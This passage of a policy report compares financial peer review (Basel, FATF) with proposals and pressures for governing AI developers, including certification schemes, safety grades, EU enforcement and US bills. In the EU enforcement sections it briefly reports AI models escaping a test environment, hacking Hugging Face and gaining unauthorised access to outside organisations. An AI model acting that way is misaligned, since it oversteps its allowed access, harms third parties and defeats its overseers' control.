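| Average | €45 billion | €8 billion | €9.3 billion |

On average the country is stricter than Basel, but Bank B holds too little capital, and the low weight encourages other banks to become like it. A grade that relied on the extras could also become outdated within months, because regulators can change or remove them. Carney's article itself calls for rolling some of them back, and the Federal Reserve (2026) changed its stress tests in September 2026 to make the resulting requirements less volatile.

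The association has a stronger case on securitisation, where the American formula covers the same risk as the Basel text. Under the current handbook, assessors should put substance before form and consider whether a difference in wording would change the outcome in practice. A national method that reliably required as much capital as the Basel text for the same assets should pass that test. Matching the Basel requirement on average is not enough if banks can choose the securitisations for which the formula is lenient.

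The European Commission made a similar request in 2014, complaining that the review ignored the additional capital EU supervisors required. Both jurisdictions wanted credit for the areas where they had chosen to be strict. Giving them that credit would have let each choose which Basel rules to follow.

### Countries that follow the rules without a grade

Many countries outside the committee have also adopted Basel standards, although they did not write them and the RCAP does not review these countries. South Korea and Taiwan had already done so with the 1988 accord. It is puzzling that a poor country with simple banks would adopt the standards, because they are meant for large international banks and their more advanced parts need supervisors who can check complicated models.

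The political scientists Emily Jones and Alexandra Zeitz, who have studied regulators outside the committee, look for the explanation in these countries' ties to the rest of the financial system. A government that wants foreign capital can use Basel III as a sign that its banks are sound. A local bank that wants to open an office abroad must satisfy the host's supervisor, who has been entitled since 1992 to turn away badly supervised banks. That supervisor can easily understand the answer "We apply Basel III." Regulators also meet colleagues from other countries and take advice from the IMF and the World Bank, which assess supervision against the committee's broader principles.

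Nobody grades a small country's capital rules, but if it keeps an older standard, investors may still wonder why, and it has little influence over what they conclude. Without review, however, partial or cosmetic adoption is easy. A regulator can adopt the simpler parts of Basel III and leave out the rest, or publish the full text without training anyone to enforce it.

### What a grade does to a powerful laggard

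The EU corrected many deviations during its review but kept the ones it cared about. The earlier comparison between expected loss (pL) and the cost of compliance (C) explains both choices. Redrafting a minor provision takes almost no effort, so the prospect of a slightly worse grade is enough to prompt it. Ending the small-business discount would have made loans more expensive for firms across the EU and needed approval from the Parliament that had denounced the committee. The EU had already received a bad grade and risked nothing else by keeping the discount.

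The EU's peers had no credible way to increase the pressure on it. In 1987 Japanese banks had feared losing access to New York and London, but by the Commission's count the EU's banks held 52 per cent of the world's banking assets in 2014, and London was inside the EU. Any country that shut out EU banks would have harmed its own borrowers and invited retaliation. The United States was poorly placed to lead such an effort because its own rules also deviated from the Basel standards.

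Bruegel thought the EU would instead lose influence, because a member that ignores agreed standards has less say over the next ones. It quoted a policymaker as saying "compliance is influence". A laggard loses influence only if the other members can do without its agreement. They could hardly write a global banking standard without the EU or the United States, so the loss was probably small.

Since 2023 the pressure has largely come from late members and fallen on those that keep to the timetable, a problem the committee had warned about in 2020. The EU offset the market-risk standard's effect on its own banks rather than shaming the United States into adopting it. Wilkes (2026) reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission would start work on permanent changes to keep up with American rules. Market risk is where banks from different countries compete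 most directly for the same customers, and fewer members apply that standard than any other part of the final package. The standard's complexity may partly explain this, but the Commission gave competition as its reason for acting. When a powerful member falls behind on a rule that affects its rivals' profits, a grade alone may not stop other members from falling behind too.

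## 2023–2026: Proposals to certify the countries that host AI developers

The FATF and the Basel Committee judge governments and leave individual banks to them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out in detail how the same approach might apply to AI. It proposes "jurisdictional certification", in which an International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries whose regulation of AI developers met an agreed standard. Members would ban imports of products whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The plan excludes AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

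### How a country would earn a certificate

Trager and colleagues do not fix a standard, but sketch one with three kinds of licence. A company would need one to train models on a large scale and another for each advanced model, for instance any that takes more than 10²⁴ calculations to train. Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would also need a licence. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ calculations a second, 1,000 of them would perform 10²⁴ in about 12 days.

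Suppose a developer in a small country plans to train such a model. It first tells the national regulator what data and hardware it will use. The developer or an outside tester then assesses the model's dangers, and the regulator controls who can use the model and how. Local data centres may not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The IAIO normally deals only with the government, checking that it has these rules and can reliably enforce them. If the IAIO refuses a certificate, members bar the country's models and any foreign car whose steering software relies on one.

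A government without enough experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) distinguishes two versions of enforcement. In the basic version, each member chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. This addresses a common problem with sanctions: every government would rather let others bear the cost of imposing them. The restrictions apply automatically, and governments that wanted to spare a laggard would have to agree to change the rules. But the strong version is harder to start, and if one large market left, others might follow.

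### Aviation's penalty and the FATF's test

The import ban resembles the rules for airlines and ships. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but leaves penalties to national authorities. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. The International Maritime Organization audits countries similarly, and ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fail.

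The IAIO would mainly borrow the FATF's test of results. It would probably judge whether a country's regulation achieved defined outcomes, as the FATF does with its 11 effectiveness ratings. Trager and colleagues also describe the FATF's lists as its version of certification. But the FATF lists 21 jurisdictions and leaves the rest alone, while IAIO members would shut every country out of their markets until it had a certificate. If both bodies decided by consensus, a deadlock could keep a laggard off the FATF's list, but at the IAIO it would leave the country uncertified and shut out.

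Trager and colleagues proposed certifying countries rather than companies mainly to protect secrets. An international inspector who examined a leading developer closely enough to judge its safety might learn how to build its models, and could pass this on to a rival state. A national regulator would inspect the developer instead and keep those details from international inspectors. National regulators can also act faster than an international body, and governments could choose their own way of meeting the standard.

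Under country-level certification, a careful developer in a lax country would lose its foreign customers, and a careless one in a certified country could keep selling until its regulator noticed. The American entry test for foreign banks has the same flaw.

As evidence that such systems work, Trager and colleagues point out that airliner accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain some of that improvement. They also cite the sharp rise in countries' compliance with the FATF's Recommendations, but this measures the laws countries have passed rather than the results of those laws.

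### The G7's Hiroshima process

In May 2023 the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process, and in October it published principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Shankar (2024), in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, argued that the process could expand as the FATF had. The FATF also began with the G7 and later admitted China, which has no part in the Hiroshima process. Regional bodies could adapt the standards to local risks. National AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for governments, could help enforce the principles, much as financial intelligence units did for the FATF's standards.

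Shankar doubted that grey-listing would transfer easily to AI. A grey-listed country may lose foreign money, but it is less clear what a country with poor AI safety would lose. Shankar suggested that governments might limit access to advanced AI, or to the cloud computing behind it, in countries where its use seemed too risky. The G7 would first have to agree much more closely on AI policy and data protection. Such a penalty would also mostly hurt countries that buy AI, and would have little effect on the United States, whose developers train their own models.

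### What developers report now

The Hiroshima process led to an international reporting system, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened in February 2025. Developers can answer a standard questionnaire about how they follow the code of conduct. The OECD publishes the answers but does not grade them. Even the FATF's self-assessments of the early 1990s went further, because they showed which members had not yet adopted which measures.

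Other international bodies do not grade or list developers either. AI safety institutes from several countries formed a network in 2024 and have tested models together, mainly to improve their methods. In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) argue in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the UN must lead in this field, but the Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and the panel assesses research.

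The Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which the G20 monitors threats to the financial system, has also taken up AI. In June 2026 it proposed 12 "sound practices" for banks and other financial institutions that use AI, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned the G20 that the risks of the most advanced AI "will not respect national borders", according to Roland's *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (2026). PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports that Bailey also urged regulators to prioritize the safe release of advanced models. But the FSB brings together financial authorities, which generally do not regulate AI developers.

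### Other proposals that borrow from finance

Financial bodies are one of many models for AI governance. LawAI's *International AI Institutions* reviewed 49 proposals for new institutions and sorted them into seven types. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that many scholars oppose copying any single existing body. The plan in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on the World Health Organization for emergency responses, such as halting a model's deployment, and on the World Trade Organization for settling disputes.

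*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, a proposal from about 2023 by the American think tank SCSP, would give companies votes alongside governments. Governments would have twice as many votes as companies, divided roughly in proportion to the number of large AI companies each country hosts. If 30 companies qualified with one vote each, governments would have 60 votes, and a country that hosted half the companies would have nearly 30 of them. The governments with the most developers to regulate would therefore have the most influence over the rules.

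SCSP expects investors and businesses to withdraw from countries that fail a peer review. The studies of grey-listing suggest that this effect would be modest. A bad review might even attract investors, who could infer from it that the country's developers face few restrictions.

In *The Pope and Anthropic agree*, Wagman (2026), a former chair of an FATF group on risk, argues for a coalition such as the G20. Wagman considers finance a better model than nuclear arms control because AI developers, like banks, are private companies that compete across borders. Wagman would have experts review both companies and states. This could catch a careless developer in a well-regulated country, but it would bring back the problem of protecting secrets.

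AI executives have asked for common standards too. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that the G7 accept the proposal if governments and civil society take part and enforcement is comparable to that of the FATF and Basel standards. But those standards bind powerful countries less well than this recommendation implies. The EU kept its discount on small-business loans despite its poor Basel grade, and no other Basel member penalised it.

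OpenAI went further than Hassabis by supporting a body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). The proposal is not explicitly modelled on a financial body.

| Proposal | Members | Standard | Reviewer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Countries, perhaps a few large ones at first | Minimum rules for regulating AI | The IAIO | Import ban, possibly no chips |
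| SCSP | G20, other host countries and large AI companies | Common rules on misuse, discrimination and interference in other states | Peers, who review national regulators | Loss of business and investment |
| Shankar | G7, then more countries | Hiroshima principles and code | National AI safety institutes | Undecided |
| Wagman | A broad coalition such as the G20 | Outcomes on widely accepted risks | Panels of public- and private-sector experts | Loss of market access, rising costs |
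| Brookings | G7 governments, companies and civil society | Rules on companies' behaviour, including competition | Auditors, not specified | Undecided |
| OpenAI | Governments, led by the United States and including China | Safety benchmarks | Not specified | None described |

A separate proposal covers only American developers. Fortune (2026) reported growing support for an AI body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Lawfare argues for this kind of self-regulation under federal supervision. Such a body could be part of the national system that the IAIO certified, so it would not compete with the IAIO.

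### Is there a standard to certify against?

The FATF's members agreed on a standard within a year, and some of the rules, such as the duty to keep records, were easy to check. The main countries that host AI developers have not accepted an equivalent standard for AI. The Hiroshima code is voluntary and excludes China. Trager and colleagues say their plan depends on enough international consensus about minimum standards.

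A numerical standard could also become outdated quickly. If a new method made training ten times more efficient, a developer could use 10²³ calculations to build a model that once took 10²⁴, and so avoid the licence. To adjust the threshold, the IAIO would need to know about the new method, which the developer and its government might want to keep secret. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could accept a government's recommended threshold without seeing the technical reasons, but other members would have less reason to trust that threshold.

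Wagman would judge outcomes to avoid relying on outdated technical rules. This is reasonable for frequent harms such as fraud, but it works badly for rare disasters. Suppose a country has a 2 per cent chance of a disaster each year under weak regulation and a 0.5 per cent chance under strict regulation. Its chance of getting through ten years without a disaster would be 82 per cent under weak regulation and 95 per cent under strict regulation, so reviewers could learn little about its regulation from a disaster-free decade.

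The first standard would therefore probably have to cover procedures, such as testing models before release and reporting serious incidents. Governments could agree on these sooner than on a measure of safety. But reviewers would then face the FATF's old problem of countries complying only on paper.

### Would the United States and China accept review?

The United States currently rejects the idea. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the country would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Earlier that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks.

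Trump repeated this position at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, though reports differ on the wording. In Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, he opposed "robust" regulation. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quoted him as opposing "globalist" regulation. A government that objected only to globalist rules could still regulate its own developers, which is the first thing the IAIO would look for. Neither version suggests that the US government would let foreigners review its regulation of them.

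China sounds more willing. In Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping called for cooperation on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But supporting cooperation commits China to much less than accepting review would. China has also promoted its own organisation, described in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), and might prefer to write the standards there.

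Trager and colleagues expected this difficulty. The major powers share an interest in safe aviation and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but they are rivals in AI, and each might use reviews to learn about the others' companies. Their proposed remedies include reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries and leaving inspections to national regulators. These measures would make review less intrusive, but they would not give a government that opposes review a reason to accept it.

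An import ban is supposed to provide that reason. Suppose a host country's developers earn $6 billion a year in profit from customers in member countries, and proper regulation would cost $2 billion. The host government should comply if it thinks the chance of a ban is above one in three. But if businesses in member countries would lose $15 billion by giving up the developers' models, the host government can reasonably expect the members not to impose the ban.

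The United States has the stronger position in such a dispute. In June 2026 it placed export controls on the Fable and Mythos models of Anthropic, an American developer. *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that this caused panic in Europe about its dependence on American AI. If Europe banned imports of leading American models, it would impose much the same loss of access on itself.

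The history of bank capital rules suggests another route. If the United States imposed costly rules on its AI developers, they would object to bearing the cost alone, as American banks did in 1986, and would want their Chinese rivals to face the same rules. At the 2026 G7 summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already urging countries not to "splinter" into different rules. This route would first require the American government to want stricter rules at home.

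Certification could start without the two most important host countries. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest beginning with a few major players. A group of large importers could put real pressure on smaller host countries because it could easily replace their models. This might stop developers from moving to an AI equivalent of Nauru, but it would not change the rules in the two main host countries.

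### Could members enforce the import ban?

International trade law probably allows some version of the ban. WTO agreements permit restrictions that protect life, health or essential security, provided that they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection for local companies. Trager and colleagues expect that a ban might have to pass the WTO's "necessity test", which weighs four things:

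- the importance of the public interest at stake;
- how much the measure contributes to its goal;
- how severely it restricts trade;
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

They think a ban that followed an agreed international standard would probably pass if it effectively reduced the risks, though they acknowledge debate about whether trade law covers AI at all. The last condition looks hardest to meet. An uncertified country could argue that members should test each model instead of banning all its AI, including harmless products from careful companies. Members might do better with the essential security exception, which gives governments more discretion.

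Detecting violations would be harder than defending the ban in court. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a water pump, whereas an airport can identify a foreign airline's plane. Certifiers of sustainable timber follow wood from the forest to the shop, but there is no comparable trail when an engineer downloads a model and runs it privately. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. A narrower ban on selling access to uncertified models would be easier to enforce and would still affect much of a developer's income.

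Withholding chips is more practical, because few companies make the most advanced ones. The United States already restricts China's access to them. Business Standard reported that, days before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, the United States moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to them. Checking what a country does with chips it already has is much harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that international proposals depend on technology that is not yet good enough for the purpose, such as meters inside chips and cryptographic proof that a developer followed the rules during training. The countries that control the chip supply would also decide when to withhold chips, and the United States is unlikely to use that power against its own developers.

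## 2023–2026: Pressure already put on individual AI developers

Individual developers have already faced public listing, peer review and market access penalties, although no international body like the FATF administers these measures. Non-profit groups publish grades, developers sometimes test one another's models, and governments control access to their own markets.

### Grades for nine developers

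The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, began grading developers in 2024. Its first AI Safety Index covered six companies. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C, and the other five received D+ or lower, including an F for Meta, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said then that the purpose was "not to shame anybody". The institute's latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), states the aim of creating "reputational pressure".

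For this edition, the institute gathered public documents until 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, such as how they assess risks and what information they share. One of the experts, Robert Trager, helped write the plan for certifying countries. Each expert decided how to weight the 37 indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

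FATF evaluators visit a country and question its officials. The index's reviewers had only material published by and about the companies, plus whatever the companies chose to put in the survey. A company could therefore score badly because it disclosed little about good safeguards, or score well for well-written policies it didn't follow.

| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | EU code of practice |
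|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Signed |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Signed by Google |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Refused |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Not on the list |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | Not on the list |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | Signed one chapter of three |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | Not on the list |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | Signed |

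The letter grades exaggerate some changes. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. The declines at the bottom were larger. A D starts at 1.0, so if the institute used the same boundaries in winter, xAI lost at least 0.35 points and DeepSeek at least 0.53. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but would have done so with an unchanged score, because the companies between it and the top three all fell below 1.0.

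The winter grades drew plenty of attention. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst. Of the three, only Meta had a better grade half a year later. Seven volunteers grading with their own weights cannot measure small changes precisely, and nobody knows what the companies would have done without the index. But if bad publicity were a strong incentive, more of the lowest-graded companies should have improved.

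Even the leaders have retreated from promises to pause. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger levels. A company that pauses alone loses customers to rivals that carry on, and some of the four now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The EU behaved similarly when it cancelled the effect of the Basel market-risk standard on its own banks because the United States was late to apply it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place.

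A good grade also doesn't guarantee safe conduct. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in the months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, each of the top three companies disclosed that one of its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during testing. The best grade any of the three had received for "existential safety", which covers keeping control of very advanced AI, was a D+, and no other company had done better.

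### A public list of signatories

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help them comply. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

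The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon and Microsoft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright provisions an "over-reach" and said other parts of the Act and the code would badly harm innovation, according to Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, according to TechInformed, and none of the three in the index is on the current list.

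This list is the reverse of the grey list, because it names companies that have made a promise rather than countries with known deficiencies. Companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty. Those that don't have the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance by other means, an inconvenience that a company with as many lawyers as Meta can handle. Meta still had not signed when the Commission gained the power to fine developers, a year after the duties began (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

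The list is also a poor guide to how careful a company is. Mistral signed the whole code but came last in the index, below Meta, which signed none of it and came fourth. One possible reason is that the index grades what companies do beyond what the law requires, whereas companies that sign the code commit to a way of meeting those requirements.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

The closest thing to a mutual evaluation took place in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings on 27 August.

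Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own Claude models to help with simulated misuse, such as requests about drugs and biological weapons. OpenAI's o3 did about as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that two Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. Its own o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more wrong answers. Which company did better on that test depends on how much weight is given to refusals and to wrong answers.

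Tests written by a rival can expose faults that a developer's own tests miss. But the two companies had no common standard, gave no grades and examined finished models rather than the decisions behind them. The companies were also commercial rivals, and a few weeks before the results appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

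The exercise also involved the two companies that later came first and second in the index. Unlike an FATF member, a developer can decline to be tested, which keeps any problems the tests would have found hidden.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could in principle make such tests a condition of membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Applicants must build frontier (that is, the most capable) models, show a commitment to developing them safely, and contribute to the Forum's work. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, which can help a careful company fix a weakness that another has found. But the Forum does not publish grades of its members, and a developer outside it can still sell its models.

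The American government is now demanding a different kind of outside review. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, but the demand also covers developers that never volunteered for a review.

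### xAI's late safety framework

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, has faced nearly every kind of pressure in turn. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, it was one of 16 companies that promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework was supposed to say which risks the company would find intolerable and what it would do to stay below that level. If it could not do so, it promised not to develop or release the model.

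| Date | Pressure from others | What xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Seoul deadline | Published a draft and promised a revised version within three months |
| May 2025 | The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out the missed date | Missed its own deadline |
| July 2025 | Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI | Released Grok 4 without a safety report; said on 31 July that it would sign the EU code's safety chapter |
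| August 2025 | EU legal duties began on 2 August | Published a framework and a report on Grok 4 on 20 August |
| December 2025 | The index gave xAI a D | |
| January 2026 | The EU opened an investigation into X over Grok | |
| July 2026 | The index gave xAI an F | |

xAI's draft of February 2025 applied only to unspecified future models, not to the ones it was already selling. The August version covered current models and set numerical limits. One limit used MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure about what it believes, and xAI would accept a model that lied in fewer than half of cases. Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors developers' safety practices, reviewed the document in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025).

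xAI's framework came about five weeks after rivals criticized the release of Grok 4 and less than three weeks after the EU's duties took effect. xAI had just agreed to sign the safety chapter, which requires a framework. Either the criticism or the law could explain the timing, or xAI might simply have finished a late document. The law is the more convincing explanation, because xAI had already missed two deadlines when bad press was the only penalty. It produced only a draft in February and nothing in May. The Future of Life Institute also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

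The evidence that xAI became more careful is much weaker. The institute's reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team. They also found that nothing in xAI's procedures tied release decisions to breaches of its limits, which made the limits "effectively non-binding". xAI now has the required document but does not seem to be constrained much by it, which resembles the gap between technical compliance and effectiveness in the FATF's reviews.

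xAI's sister company, the social network X, moved faster when it risked losing users. In January 2026 people were using Grok on X to make sexualised images of real people. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and X restricted the editing of such images within days. The European Commission also opened a formal investigation into X under a separate law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). With several governments acting at once, it is impossible to say which of them X was responding to. The harm was also visible to anyone with an account, and a regulator could easily check whether it had stopped. Neither is true of the rare disasters that safety frameworks are supposed to prevent.

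### What the EU can do to a developer

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents and commission evaluations, which may include access to a model's source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to ask a developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concern about it. The Commission may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The two can first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer may offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding. This process is similar to the FATF's action plans, except that a developer can be fined for breaking its commitments, up to 3 per cent of worldwide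 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with worldwide sales of €10 billion a year, €2 billion of them in the EU, could be fined at most €300 million. If it had to withdraw all its models from the EU, it would lose €2 billion of sales every year. It would lose less than that in profit, but for a developer with many European customers, withdrawal is still the greater threat. It is also the penalty that would most harm European businesses that depend on the models.

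The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented theft of the models, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one.

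In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the recipients of the AI Office's information requests. The requests concerned two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps, escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that the companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies, because its duties concern models that a company places on the EU market and these incidents happened during the companies' own tests.

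So the EU began with two of the best-graded companies in the index rather than the worst. That choice is defensible because attackers need a capable model to get useful help. The weakest link is therefore the least careful developer among those whose models are good enough to be dangerous. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that rates developers' risk management, made a similar case to Soares, arguing that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

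It has to choose its cases carefully anyway, because only 34 of its 145 staff work on regulation and compliance, and another 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Political retaliation is a further risk. When the EU announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". A developer may therefore think the chance (p) of a large fine is small, even though the loss (L) would be considerable.

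### State laws and the bills before Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. For a company with $10 billion of annual revenue, $3 million is 0.03 per cent of revenue, a hundredth of the maximum EU fine.

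SB 53 lets each developer set its own level of safety by writing a framework, which it must then follow by law. A strict company therefore takes on more legal risk than a lax one. If one framework forbids the release of a model that lies in 5 per cent of test cases and another allows 50 per cent, only the first company would break the law by releasing a model that lies in 20 per cent. Because the frameworks are published, outsiders can at least compare them.

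States can also use general consumer law. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Such suits don't require an AI statute, but they usually come after the harm has occurred.

The federal government has meanwhile delayed releases without a new law. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess what the model could do. The government had already restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over concerns about hacking, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. Hiscott and colleagues reported in August that the White House has a framework for evaluating such models but decided not to publish it. A developer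 that does not know the test can only ask officials what they want, whereas a country facing a FATF review can count its ratings to see how close it is to referral. The public also cannot check whether officials treat companies equally.

Three bills before Congress would put these powers into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues.

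| Bill | Who tests the models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for models' unintended actions against others |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Set no binding federal safety standards |

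Hashim considers the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with a Republican backer. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release. That would cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which a rule about sales might miss. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. None of the three would override stricter state laws.

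Under these bills, each company would be judged on its own models, so a careful developer would not suffer for neglect by a rival or by its own government. But one government would make the final decision on the companies that matter most to its economy, which is a concern given Japan's leniency towards its banks in the 1990s.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also use market access to punish a developer for being too restrictive. In 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Such a designation lets the Pentagon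 keep a company's products out of military systems, including systems that other contractors supply.

Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human control, and that mass surveillance of citizens was incompatible with democracy. It saw the designation as punishment for saying so. The Pentagon held that the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide among lawful uses. It also argued that a company able to influence its models after delivery could interfere with military operations, which would make it a security risk whatever its motives.

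Courts have accepted parts of both arguments. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

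The security argument has some merit because an army has good reason to avoid a system that its supplier can change during a war. But most developers can update their models, so the argument does not explain why the Pentagon singled out the one that asked for limits. Other developers could reasonably conclude that asking for limits would hurt them.

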